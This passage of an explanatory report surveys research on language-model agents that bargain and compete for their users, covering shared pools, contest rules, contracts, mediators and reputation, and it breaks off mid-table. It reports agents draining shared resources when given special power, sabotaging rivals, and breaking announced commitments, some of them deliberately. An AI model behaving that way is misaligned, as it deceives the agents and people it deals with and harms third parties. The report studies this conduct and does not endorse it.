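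*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that users of weaker agents lose money to stronger ones. But a better model does not always get its user a larger share. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) examined deals in which buyers and suppliers both lost value by waiting. Flagship models fell only 1.1 percentage points short of the best possible joint result, compared with about 3.6 for mid-tier models. Capability clearly changed how the two sides split the gains in only one situation, where a patient buyer faced an impatient seller. Only flagship buyers exploited the seller's impatience. This suggests a stronger agent gains most when its opponent has a weakness to exploit.

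The same skills should help an agent that proposes a rule. It has to estimate what its rivals would get from a fight, find a measure that suits its user, and present it as neutral. Nobody has yet measured how much more a strong model gains than a weak one from writing a contest's rules.

### When one agent can take whatever is left

An agent may also have more rights than the others. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* tests this with four agents that share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round, an agent can take up to $30. It earns a third of what it takes, and all four earn a quarter of what they leave. If less than $12 remains, the pool is gone for good. Otherwise, the remainder doubles, up to $120.

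In the basic version, all four agents have equal rights and choose at the same time. In the second, one agent, called the boss, chooses after seeing what the others took. In the third, the last agent to choose is a king, who can take everything that remains. In the fourth, the king also announces the size of the pool before the others choose and can lie about it. The agents cannot otherwise talk or punish each other.

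Averaged over eleven models, the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds was 35% lower with a boss than among equals, 73% lower with a king, and 87% lower with a king who could lie. GPT-5's pool survived every run with a boss and none with a king. GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash were more restrained as kings, and their pools survived every run, but when the king could lie, GPT-4o's survived only 60% of runs. Each single-model figure comes from five runs.

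Most of the kings did not gain from their power. Four equal GPT-5 agents earned 925 in total, or about 231 each. With a king, the whole group earned 185, so the king would have earned less than an equal even if it had received everything. The same is true of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and o4-mini. The GPT-4o and o3 kings played better in the runs that lasted. They took little until the final round, when there were no later rounds to harm, and then took a large share.

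In separate tests of six models, all six could predict the pool's regrowth almost perfectly, and they chose the sustainable plan over immediate gain at least 92% of the time, so poor arithmetic does not explain why the others took too much. An agent with special rights may therefore ruin a resource that it knows how to preserve. This result applies only to groups that cannot bargain with the powerful agent or punish it.

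### Fixing the rule before anyone knows who it favours

One remedy for a slanted rule is to choose it well before it applies. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) takes this idea from James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. In 1962 they argued that people who disagree about particular outcomes may still agree on rules if they do not know what position they will be in when the rules apply. They also explained why people might not always want to require everyone's consent. Requiring more votes makes it harder for one group to harm the rest, but agreement takes longer. The best rule minimizes the combined losses from harm and delay.

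Hutschemaekers (2024) tested this question on GPT-4o in *Reproducing the “Flip a Coin or Vote” experiment*. The model is now so old that the result is mainly of historical interest. Groups of three decided whether to carry out a public project from which each member would gain or lose a few euros. Each member first chose between two ways of deciding, and the computer applied one member's choice, picked at random. The two options came from a list of four: a majority vote, a coin flip, never carrying out the project, and a system of payments that rewards members for reporting honestly what the project is worth to them.

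GPT-4o chose the better rule for the group 67% of the time before it was told its own stake, 40% when it was told it would lose from the project, and 85% when it was told it would gain. People in the original experiment followed the same pattern, with 71%, 44% and 75%. The better rule was often one that could approve the project, which was also in the interest of those who stood to gain, so their high figure probably does not mean that they were more public-spirited.

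For the server, this remedy would have to come before the agents received their orders, because an agent told to write a Rust version knows immediately which contests it should prefer. The server's operator could publish a standing rule, such as an equal weighting of all four measures, before anyone assigns a language. Nobody could then be sure whom the rule would help, although a user who read it first could still choose a language to suit it.

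### Letting the rivals choose

If the agents already know their positions, the proposer could suggest a contest and let the others pick the measure. That may only shift the advantage to another agent, since TypeScript's agent would pick ease of change. A better version lets each agent name one measure and weights the three measures equally. If Rust's agent names speed, Go's names build time and TypeScript's names ease of change, Go wins with 24 points to TypeScript's 22 and Rust's 16. Naming memory instead of speed would not help Rust. Agents could still invent measures on which only their own version does well, so they would need an agreed list to choose from.

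Agents can use a simpler method when the resource can be divided. Maya's agent splits the night into two schedules, and Tom's agent picks one. Maya's agent therefore has good reason to make both schedules acceptable to Maya. It still has some advantage if it knows what Tom needs, because it can make one schedule just good enough for him to choose and leave the better one for Maya.

### Drawing lots

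A lottery doesn't use a measure that the rule-writer could slant in its own favor. If three agents have equal chances at a prize of 90, the lottery is worth 30 to each. An equal contest is worth 24 to each, because every agent pays an entry cost of 6. The fishers of Alanya drew lots for their starting places for much the same reason.

Agents need a draw that none of them can rig. Each can choose a secret number and publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that the others cannot use to work out the number but can check against it later. Once all the fingerprints are public, the agents reveal their numbers, add them up and divide the sum by three. The remainder, 0, 1 or 2, determines the winner. As long as one agent chose its number at random, the others cannot control the result. An agent that sees it is about to lose might refuse to reveal its number, so the rules must count a refusal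 as a loss.

A lottery's drawback is that it ignores quality. Based on the table of scores, it would pick a server with 27 total points on average, while a contest on all four measures would pick one with 31. Whether the extra four points justify three entry costs depends on how much the users value them.

### Equal budgets in an auction

An auction can account for how much each user needs the resource, but richer users have an advantage when bidders pay with real money. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes auctions to divide resources fairly among agents and discusses special currencies for agents to pay with. Such a currency would let an operator give every user the same budget.

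Suppose Maya and Tom each get 100 credits to bid for two nights of computing. Monday night is worth 90 to Maya and Tuesday night 10, while Tom values them at 30 and 70. If their agents bid in proportion to these values, Maya gets Monday, worth 90 to her, and Tom gets Tuesday, worth 70 to him. Splitting each night equally would have given each of them a share worth only 50.

The operator would have to give budgets to users instead of agents, because otherwise users could get more credits by running more agents. Even then, a better agent could bid more skilfully with the same credits. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that agents pay each other for giving way, whereas the losers of the bake-off received no compensation. In their example, two assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation, and the one that yields receives credits that it can spend on something more important to its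 user.

### Bringing in a judge

An outside judge can choose the measure without favouring any one agent's user, as the release manager did by setting the priority order for the agents in the merge queue. The judge needs to be independent of the agents and have enough authority for them to accept its decision. A human judge may be too slow for agents that can do a lot of damage in minutes, so users may prefer to appoint another language model.

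But a model can be neutral between the agents and still be easy to steer. If its criterion depends on how the question is worded, as *Fair Like Us?* found, whichever agent words the question has an advantage. The study recommends asking the model to report which criterion it applied. It also warns that models apply stricter standards of fairness than people do, and that they represent people worst when no perfectly fair division exists and somebody has to accept an approximation. The server is such a case, because only one agent could have it. If many services used the same model as a judge, they might all reject the same workable compromises.

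### Narrowing the gap between agents

None of these rules would stop a better negotiator from getting better terms wherever agents still bargain. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) reviews two proposals for this problem: giving everyone access to a basic agent service, and giving agents credentials that show their capability, so that they can deal only with agents of similar ability. The paper says neither is likely to be easy, and notes that agents could also reduce some existing inequalities, such as online platforms' power over their users. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) similarly argues that widely available agents could help consumers by comparing prices and exposing deceptive pricing.

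A basic service would help only if it kept up with the best models, since Haiku's disadvantage came from facing a better model. Matching by ability would protect weaker agents from the strongest negotiators but would also cut them off from many possible deals. On a shared server, an agent cannot choose its rivals. Users may not press for either remedy, because the people with weaker agents in Project Deal did not realise they were losing out.

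### Is a slanted rule better than none?

Agents may sometimes be better off accepting a slanted contest without trying any of these remedies. If the Rust agent proposes a contest that gives it a 50% chance of winning and each rival 25%, it expects 39 and each rival expects 16.5, whereas a continued fight would have given each of them 10. The rivals could hold out for an equal contest, worth 24 to each, but they would get only 10 if the talks collapsed. They should therefore hold out only if they have at least a 46% chance of succeeding. The Rust agent may have been right to call its proposal both self-serving and principled.

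This argument's weakness is that it takes the fight as given, when the agents on the server started it themselves. An agent that sabotages its rivals lowers what they can expect from continuing to fight. If that falls from 10 to 0, the largest chance the saboteur can claim rises from 64% to 87%, and its proposal is still no worse for anyone than more fighting. But the rivals who accept a 25% chance have each lost 13.5 compared with drawing lots at the start.

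The server's operator could remove the reward for sabotage by deciding what happens if the agents fail to agree. For example, it could block all changes after an hour and draw lots. Each agent could then expect 30 on average and would refuse any contest that gave it less than a 40% chance of winning a prize of 90. Three agents cannot all have a 40% chance, so they would hold a contest only if it was likely to produce a better server than the lottery. If their chances were equal, the winning version would have to be worth at least 108.

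## What makes a commitment binding, and does binding help?

In a game of Chicken, an agent can gain by binding itself to grab. In Maya and Tom's original dilemma, it is a mistake for an agent to bind only itself to restraint. Two restrained agents get 3 each for their users, two grabbers get 1 each, and a lone grabber gets 5 while the other user gets nothing. If Maya's agent irrevocably limits itself to its most important runs, Tom's agent does best to grab, and Maya gets 0. A commitment can help both users only if it depends on what the other agent does.

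### Contracts with payments

Suppose the agents sign a contract under which an agent that grabs pays an amount $t$ to the other agent's user. If both grab, the payments cancel out.

| | Tom's agent restrains | Tom's agent grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **Maya's agent restrains** | 3, 3 | $t$, 5 − $t$ |
| **Maya's agent grabs** | 5 − $t$, $t$ | 1, 1 |

If Tom's agent shows restraint, Maya gets 3 from restraint and 5 − $t$ from grabbing, so restraint is better when $t$ is above 2. If Tom's agent grabs, she gets $t$ from restraint and 1 from grabbing, so restraint is better when $t$ is above 1. Any payment above 2 therefore makes restraint the better choice whatever the other agent does.

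The threshold is the same as for a fine, but a payment also compensates the other user. If only one agent grabs, the other user gets nothing under a fine of 1.5. Under a payment of 1.5, the other user gets 1.5, which is more than the 1 they would get with no deal.

Both agents should sign, because each user can expect 3 under a contract with a high enough payment for grabbing, and only 1 without a contract. The contract should take effect only if both sign, because an agent that signed alone would owe money for grabbing but receive none when its rival grabbed.

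The same payment works for both agents here only because their payoffs are symmetric. If a lone grab were worth 5.5 to Tom, the payment would have to exceed 2.5 to deter his agent. Agents seem to find asymmetric cases harder. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), language models negotiated contracts in forms ranging from ordinary language to formal terms, and performed poorly in asymmetric settings.

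### Mediators

A mediator can produce the same outcome without payments. Suppose the server's operator offers to choose for any agent that delegates to it, and publishes its rule in advance. If both agents delegate, the mediator chooses restraint for both. If only one delegates, the mediator chooses to grab for that agent. Maya's payoffs are as follows.

| | Tom's agent delegates | Tom's agent restrains | Tom's agent grabs |
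|---|---|---|---|
| **Maya's agent delegates** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **Maya's agent restrains** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Maya's agent grabs** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Delegating never gives Maya less than another choice would, and it gives her more if Tom's agent delegates too. Tom's agent faces the same payoffs. If it grabs rather than delegating, the mediator grabs for Maya, and Tom gets 1 instead of 3.

The second half of the rule is essential because, if the mediator also restrained an agent that delegated alone, Tom's agent could choose not to delegate, grab and get 5, leaving Maya with nothing. Even with a good rule, both agents grabbing remains an equilibrium, because Maya gains nothing by delegating if Tom's agent is certain to grab. But she loses nothing either, so her agent has no reason to avoid delegating as long as it trusts the mediator to follow its rule.

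### Published code

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a conditional commitment he called program equilibrium, which needs no third party to make decisions. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. Maya's agent could submit a program that restrains itself if Tom's program is identical and grabs otherwise. If Tom's agent submits the same text, each user gets 3. If it submits anything else, Maya's program grabs, and Tom gets at most 1.

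Exact matching is fragile because one extra space in Tom's program would make both programs grab. The agents would have to agree on the text first, and they might want different texts. Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet proved in 2010 that conditional commitments between two players can support any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what it could guarantee itself. Each user can guarantee 1 in the dilemma, so a pair of programs could also support a lopsided deal in which Tom's agent grabs three nights in five and Maya averages 1.2. The programs can make either deal binding, but the agents still have to bargain over which one to adopt.

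Nobody can predict a language model's choices by reading its code, the way they could with a short program. Maya's agent could let a short script decide for it, but Tom's agent would still need proof that the server will run that script and that Maya's agent has no other way to submit jobs.

### A future and a memory

Agents that expect to meet again can punish each other without a contract. Suppose that after each night there is a probability $\delta$ of another one. Both agents show restraint until one of them grabs, and from then on they both grab every night. If Maya's agent keeps to this plan, she gets 3 each night. If it grabs tonight, she gets 5 tonight and 1 on every later night. Restraint is at least as good if

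$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ 5+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta\ge\frac12.$$

With an 80% chance of another night after each night, the agents can expect five nights. Restraint gives Maya an expected total of 15, compared with 9 if she grabs on the first night.

This works only if the agents do not know which night will be the last. On a known last night, neither agent has future cooperation to lose, so both grab. Their choices on the night before then cannot affect the last night, so both grab on that night too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier night. The agents also need a stored record of earlier nights.

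If Maya's agent meets a different agent each night, its reputation depends on future partners seeing its record. A list of grabs alone doesn't distinguish an agent that grabs only to punish known grabbers from one that exploits restrained partners. A record that also shows what each partner had done before can distinguish them, but it takes more work to read.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that contracts and mediators can sustain mutual restraint among self-interested players, as can repetition and reputation with a full record, provided further rounds are likely enough. More generally, each device can sustain any outcome that all players prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. But mutual grabbing also remains an equilibrium in the dilemmas they studied, so we can't tell from the theorem which device agents will use successfully.

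### How well language models use the devices

To find out, Tewolde and colleagues tested the devices on the same models and games in CoopEval. Earlier experiments with contracts between language-model agents, by Yocum and colleagues in 2023 and Yan and colleagues in 2024, are now mainly of historical interest. CoopEval was the first to compare several devices, using four social dilemmas:

- The prisoner's dilemma is Maya and Tom's game with smaller stakes: 2 points each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 for a lone defector.
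- The public goods game is like the contribution game that Willis and colleagues used, but with three players and contributions multiplied by 1.5 instead of doubled. Each player gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets its own price plus 2, and the other gets that same lower price minus 2. Each therefore wants to undercut the other slightly, until both name 2.
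- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a second, who decides whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if they cooperate and 4 if neither does. If the first invests and the second keeps the returns, the second gets 20 and the first nothing.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels such as "A0". They ran almost every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

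The agents wrote the contracts themselves. Each proposed a payment for every action, positive if a player who chose that action would receive money from the others and negative if the player would pay them. The agents then voted for all the proposals they approved of, and the software picked the one with the most votes, breaking ties at random. The winning contract took effect only if every agent signed it. The agents chose mediators by the same kind of vote, and each proposal specified what the mediator would do for each possible number of players who delegated to it.

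With repetition, the agents saw the last three rounds and knew that each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. With reputation, partners changed every round. In one version, agents saw their current partner's recent games, and in the other, they also saw earlier games played by that partner's partners.

In the table below, 0 is the average payoff if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average payoff after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

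| Device | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's games only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
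| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts had the highest average mainly because of the public goods game. In the other three games, mediators did about as well as contracts, and repetition scored highest in the trust game. The margins of error for contracts and mediators overlap, so the ranking of the top devices is less certain than their large advantage over having no device.

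Part of the difference between contracts and mediators arose because the weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen, often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. Once selection had made such models rare, contracts and mediators both produced almost full cooperation. Without either, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, and the average fell further. Selection also favoured selfish strategies in the simulations by Willis and colleagues, which had no contracts or mediators.

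Reputation worked poorly even though it can sustain cooperation in theory. Agents cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that models find some devices easier to understand than others. Agents can read the new payoffs in a contract, but with a reputation system they must work out what a partner's history means. The agents also had no way to agree on what counted as good behaviour, so a different reputation system might do better. Tewolde cautions that the experiment compares particular versions of each device and does not show which kind is best.

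The ranking can also change with the game. In a stag hunt, two players do best if both cooperate, and neither gains by defecting if the other cooperates, so they only need confidence in each other. Out of a best possible payoff of 5, agents averaged 3.67 without a device, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediators, 4.79 with repetition and about 4.9 with either form of reputation. GPT-4o and Qwen did especially badly with contracts, perhaps because the contracts made a simple choice harder to understand.

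An agent can sign a contract that raises the group's total but leaves the agent's own user worse off. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets if nobody cooperates. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets if everyone cooperates. Both averages varied a great deal between repetitions, but Tewolde and colleagues also noticed that Claude was sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

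All these models are old, and newer ones may write better contracts. The game also let players exchange points freely, but Maya may not be able to compensate Tom for a missed deadline, no matter how many credits her agent transfers.

### When agents choose their own side payments

CoopEval's contracts needed every player's signature. If agents can instead bind themselves to payments individually, enforcement may not be enough. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000; journal version 2005) analyses players who simultaneously make enforceable offers of the form "if these actions are taken, I will pay you this much". The players know all the payoffs, and making an offer costs nothing.

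In Maya and Tom's dilemma, each agent could offer the other's user 2.5 in return for restraint. Restraint would then be the better choice for both, and the payments would cancel out to leave 3 for each user. But Maya's agent can do better by changing its offer. It promises to return whatever Tom pays for its restraint, which cancels his offer, and to pay Tom 1.1 if his agent shows restraint. The payoffs become:

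| | Tom's agent restrains | Tom's agent grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **Maya's agent restrains** | 1.9, 4.1 | 0, 5 |
| **Maya's agent grabs** | 3.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

Maya's agent now does better by grabbing, regardless of what Tom's agent does. Tom's agent then chooses the action that gives Tom 1.1 over the one that gives him 1. Maya gets 3.9 instead of 3, but the users' combined payoff falls from 6 to 5. Tom's agent has the same reason to change its offer.

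Jackson and Wilkie proved that a two-player outcome can be stable only if it gives each player at least what that player could secure if it alone made offers. Each agent here could secure almost 4 for its user. The highest total in the game is 6, so no outcome can give both users that much, and no fixed pair of offers can sustain mutual restraint. Jackson and Wilkie also showed that side payments can upset an efficient equilibrium that existed without them.

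Each agent uses its offers to steer the other for its own user's benefit. A contract that both must sign prevents this, since Maya's agent cannot rewrite it alone. If both agents have signed the earlier contract with $t$ set at 3, no combination of actions gives either user more than 3, so neither agent could secure more by adding its own offers. Mutual restraint therefore survives by Jackson and Wilkie's test.

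*Alternate contracts for side payments* showed that efficient outcomes can survive, in a certain sense, more often when two players make offers in turn than when they make them at the same time. Jackson and Wilkie expected that where private offers fail, institutions would emerge, such as limits on the contracts players may write, third parties that hold deposits, and binding adjudication.

### What a contract leaves out

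An enforceable contract that everyone has signed still covers only what its terms can describe. Suppose Maya's and Tom's agents have a contract that prevents grabbing. At the end of the night, each agent could also clear its temporary files, which would lower its own user's payoff by 0.5 and raise the other user's by 1.5. If both did, each user would get 4 instead of 3. But the log records only computing hours, so the contract cannot reward clearing files, and a self-interested agent doesn't do it. Raising the payment an agent owes for grabbing would not change this.

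Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, prove a general result about such gaps. They group together all the situations that a contract cannot tell apart. Within a group, the contract must apply the same rule throughout, even if the best actions differ from one situation to another. The theorem holds when three conditions are met:

- Some groups contain situations that call for different actions, so no single set of actions is best throughout the group.
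- In some of those situations, none of the best outcomes is an equilibrium for self-interested players under the contract.
- Those situations occur with more than zero probability.

The expected total payoff must then fall short of the best possible, even if the players always reach the best equilibrium available. The proof is short and relies mostly on the second condition. If the best outcome is not an equilibrium, self-interested players who reach an equilibrium must get a worse outcome. It is harder to determine how often real contracts meet this condition. Huang and colleagues argue that contracts covering every contingency are unrealistic, and they acknowledge that the result does not apply to such contracts or to unlimited payments conditional on the right outcome. In their preprint, they concluded that "no realistic mechanism" can eliminate the loss, but they changed this to "no common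 mechanism" in the conference abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*.

Their solution is to use agents that care about everyone's payoff. A prosocial agent in their model maximises

$$u_i+\lambda W,$$

where $u_i$ is its own payoff, $W$ is the sum of everyone's payoffs, and $\lambda$ is the weight it gives to that sum. Clearing the files lowers the agent's own payoff by 0.5 and raises the sum by 1, so an agent with $\lambda$ above ½ would do it without any contract.

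Huang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player chose whether to cooperate and how much effort to make, but a contract could depend only on whether players cooperated. The researchers told some agents to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's, and gave the rest neither instruction. The table shows how efficient the outcomes were, averaged over the five models, with 100% as the best possible score.

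| | Told to maximise own payoff | Neither instruction | Told to maximise group's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | 0.0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |
| **Written contract, not enforced** | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100.0% |
| **Contract enforced by code** | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |

Enforcement helped the selfish agents, but they then acted selfishly in choosing how much effort to make, which the contract could not control. With enforced contracts, they cooperated on the visible choice 82% of the time, but efficiency stayed around 40%. Without the effort choice, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents shrank from 60 percentage points to 16, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

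Agents without either instruction did about as well with an unenforced contract as with an enforced one. Enforcement therefore seems most useful for agents whose users told them to be selfish. Agents with no contract also could not communicate, so some of the improvement over having no contract may have come from being able to talk.

The prosocial agents' near-perfect scores are unsurprising, since the researchers told them to pursue the outcome being measured. The games also had no conflict between efficiency and fairness, because the best total was also the best outcome for each player. When one user has to lose for the total to rise, an agent that maximises the total may sacrifice its own user. Prosocial agents are also easy to exploit. Huang and colleagues note that a single selfish agent can earn more than the others while making the group collapse. They suggest that agents might inspect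 each other's code for prosociality before working together.

#### Binding agents to a bad rule

The researchers also had agents negotiate catch limits in the fishing game that Piatti and colleagues introduced. Enforced contracts made the fish last longer. When the stock regrew at a known rate, the fish lasted 8.3 months on average instead of 6.2. But efficiency fell from 0.84 to 0.65, because the agents set their limits far below what the lake could sustain. When an enforced contract was provably inefficient, they renegotiated in only 12% of rounds.

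Unenforced contracts in ordinary language increased the total catch under the same conditions. How well an enforced limit works depends on where it is set, and agents that ignore an overly strict limit may do better than agents forced to obey it. Even when code enforced the limit, selfish agents tried to exceed it in 28% of rounds, compared with 39% when nothing enforced it.

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language models also wrote contracts that left out contingencies they could have described in ordinary language. Their contracts were worth less than those of a simple program that made concessions by a fixed method. The models broke contracts when it suited them, and the paper concludes that reliable compliance will need real institutional incentives.

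### Who would enforce the contracts?

In these experiments, the researchers' software enforced the contracts. It transferred CoopEval's points automatically and cut each catch in the fishing game to the agreed limit. The operator of a shared server could similarly enforce a five-hour cap by having the scheduler reject any job that would take an agent over it. Neither agent could then break the cap, so nobody would have to prove a breach afterwards.

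Agents that work for different companies may have no common operator. They increasingly communicate through shared protocols, which are standard message formats. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents negotiate and delegate tasks to each other. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, point out that over 150 organisations have adopted A2A, but neither protocol checks whether a negotiation is efficient or open to manipulation.

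One proposal is a program that sits between the agents and checks each message before passing it on. In bargaining, it would check that offers come in turn and do not allocate more than exists, and that nobody moves the deadline. In a sealed auction, it would hide bids from rivals until bidding closes, then check each revealed bid against a digital fingerprint sent earlier. If a message broke a firm rule, the program would return it to the sender. If an offer only looked like a mistake, such as one worse for the sender than its last, the program would flag it but let it through.

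Albayaydh and Zhao tested the idea on two small Llama models, with 30 trials in each condition. Two agents divided 100 units of each of two goods, and each agent valued a different good more. Giving each agent all of its preferred good would produce a total value of 400, while splitting both goods equally would produce 300. With free conversation, the agents agreed in roughly 93–97% of trials, after correction for a fault in the software that detected agreements. A fixed message format raised the agreement rate to 100%. Adding the checks made outcomes less variable but hardly changed average efficiency, which went from 76% to 78% for one model and from 84% to 83% for the other.

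In a separate auction test, truthful bidding was every agent's best strategy, and the bidder with the highest value always won. One model bid its exact value of 90 in all 30 trials, but the other did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. Checking that a bid matches its fingerprint cannot show whether the bid is truthful. In a third test, three agents had to agree on how to divide five tasks, and only one of 24 attempts succeeded. The researchers' access ran out before they could run the version with checks, so the 23 failures are not evidence against the checks.

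The larger limitation is that the program checks what agents send each other during a negotiation, not what they do afterwards. Maya's agent could send a valid acceptance of a five-hour cap and then use eight hours. Enforcing the cap would require control over the server or over money the agent stands to lose. For example, each agent could deposit credits with a third party, which would pay them to the other user if the agent broke the agreement.

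Someone would still have to prove a breach. AEI's *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract?*, a think-tank commentary, argues that data logs, model weights and an agent's own explanations are unlikely to meet legal standards of proof. Because many AI systems behave unpredictably, it may also be hard to tell a deliberate breach from an accident.

Weak evidence makes a larger payment necessary. If the third party can prove only a fraction $q$ of breaches and never penalises an innocent agent, a grabber expects to pay $qt$. That amount must exceed 2 for restraint to be the better choice whatever the other agent does, so

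$$t>\frac{2}{q}.$$

If the third party can prove half of all breaches from the logs, the payment must be above 4 credits. If each agent has deposited only 3 credits and has nothing else to lose, the third party must be able to prove more than two thirds of breaches. Otherwise, an agent that cares only about its user's payoff will still grab when it expects the other to show restraint.

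## Do agents keep promises that nothing enforces?

If nobody can prove a breach or collect a payment for one, Maya's and Tom's agents can rely only on each other's word. Economists call this cheap talk and have studied when to believe it. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, trace the theory to Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, who showed in 1982 that costless messages can convey information even though they bind nobody. Messages convey more when the two sides' interests are closer. Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin's 1996 survey calls a statement about what the speaker will do self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it, and self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when it was true.

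A promise of restraint in Maya and Tom's dilemma is neither self-committing nor self-signalling. In a game of Chicken, "I will grab" is self-committing, because if Tom's agent believed it, Tom's agent would restrain itself, and grabbing would then be the best move for Maya's agent. The statement is not self-signalling, because an agent that was going to restrain itself would also benefit if Tom's agent believed it would grab.

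Talk works better in a stag hunt. In the version that El Mir and colleagues used, four hunters get 10 each if they all hunt a stag. If any of them hunts a hare instead, those who hunt the stag get nothing. A hunter who expects the others to hunt the stag does best by joining them. A hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do, and so gains nothing by misleading them. In an earlier experiment with this game, language models cooperated 0% of the time when they could not communicate and 96.7% of the time when each could first broadcast a single word.

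Training may also have made models reluctant to break their word, which would work like the fine in Maya and Tom's contract.

### Promises that researchers made for the models

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games, each played once in groups of three to five:

- In the dinner game, the diners split the bill equally. With five diners, ordering the expensive dish instead of the cheap one makes a diner 3.8 better off and costs the other four 4.8 in total.
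- In the bar game, everyone who goes out gets 10 if fewer than half the group goes, and otherwise loses 5. Staying at home pays nothing.
- In the fishing game, each player catches up to five fish. If the total exceeds three per player, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything.
- In the volunteer game, a volunteer gets nothing and everyone else gets 1. If nobody volunteers, everyone loses 5.
- In the public goods game, each player has five tokens and can put any number into a pool, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally.
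- In the weakest link game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and pays 2 per unit. Everyone then earns 3 per unit of the lowest effort in the group.

The researchers wrote the announcements themselves. For example, they told a model that it had publicly announced a catch of two fish and that two other fishers had each announced four, then asked how many it would actually catch. They covered every distinct combination of announcements, asked each question five times and took the most common answer. On average, the models' answers differed from their assigned announcements in 56.6% of cases. The rate ranged from 29.4% for the small Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash and hardly changed with group size.

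Many of these breaches harmed nobody. In the example, a model that keeps its promise brings the total catch to ten, one more than the lake can sustain, and everyone gets nothing. If it catches one fish instead of two, it saves the lake and gets one fish. Shi and colleagues therefore sorted the breaches by who gained, assuming that everyone else did as announced.

| Kind of breach | Effect on the agent | Effect on the group | How often models committed one when they could |
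|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Better off | No worse off | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Better off | Worse off | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | No better off | Better off | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | No better off | No better off | 19.3% |

On average, the models were about half as likely to take a gain that harmed the group as one that did not, but they differed widely. A player that cares only about its own payoff would break half of the assigned promises in the dinner game (every promise to order the cheap dish) and five in six in the public goods game (all but the promise to contribute nothing). GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini both matched this player, breaking 50% of promises in the dinner game and 83% in the public goods game. Qwen3-30B kept every promise in the public goods game.

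Shi and colleagues also used GPT-5.1 to read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. In about half of the cases, the reasoning never mentioned the announcement. The models used words like "lie" or "betray", or treated the announcement as a strategic move, in only about one in six. GPT-5-mini failed to mention the announcement in 83% of its cases, compared with 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers concluded that most of the models were maximising payoffs without reflection, not deliberately deceiving.

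But the prompt asked only for "brief reasoning", so a model could have noticed the broken promise without mentioning it. One recorded breach hardly looks like a decision. Qwen3-30B argued that it should honour its promise to catch nothing and concluded that "0 is optimal", but its recorded catch was five.

The models also had no part in making these promises. A model might reasonably treat an assigned promise as less binding than one it made itself, although Shi and colleagues expected that a model willing to break an assigned promise would break its own as well.

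### Promises that agents made themselves

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents make their own promises in the same six games. Groups of five agents played ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan. The agents then announced their intended actions one after another, so later speakers knew what earlier ones had said. After all the announcements, each agent privately chose its action. The agents then saw what everyone had done and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and the researchers included these ratings in the next round's planning prompt. They ran 126 combinations of games, models and speaking positions 20 times each, which gave about 126,000 observations of one agent in one round.

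An agent broke its commitment if its action differed from its announcement. The breach was a premeditated deviation if the agent's private plan before the announcement already differed from what it announced. The table shows how often agents broke their commitments in groups where every agent ran on the same model, with the premeditated share of those breaches in brackets.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
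|---|---|---|---|
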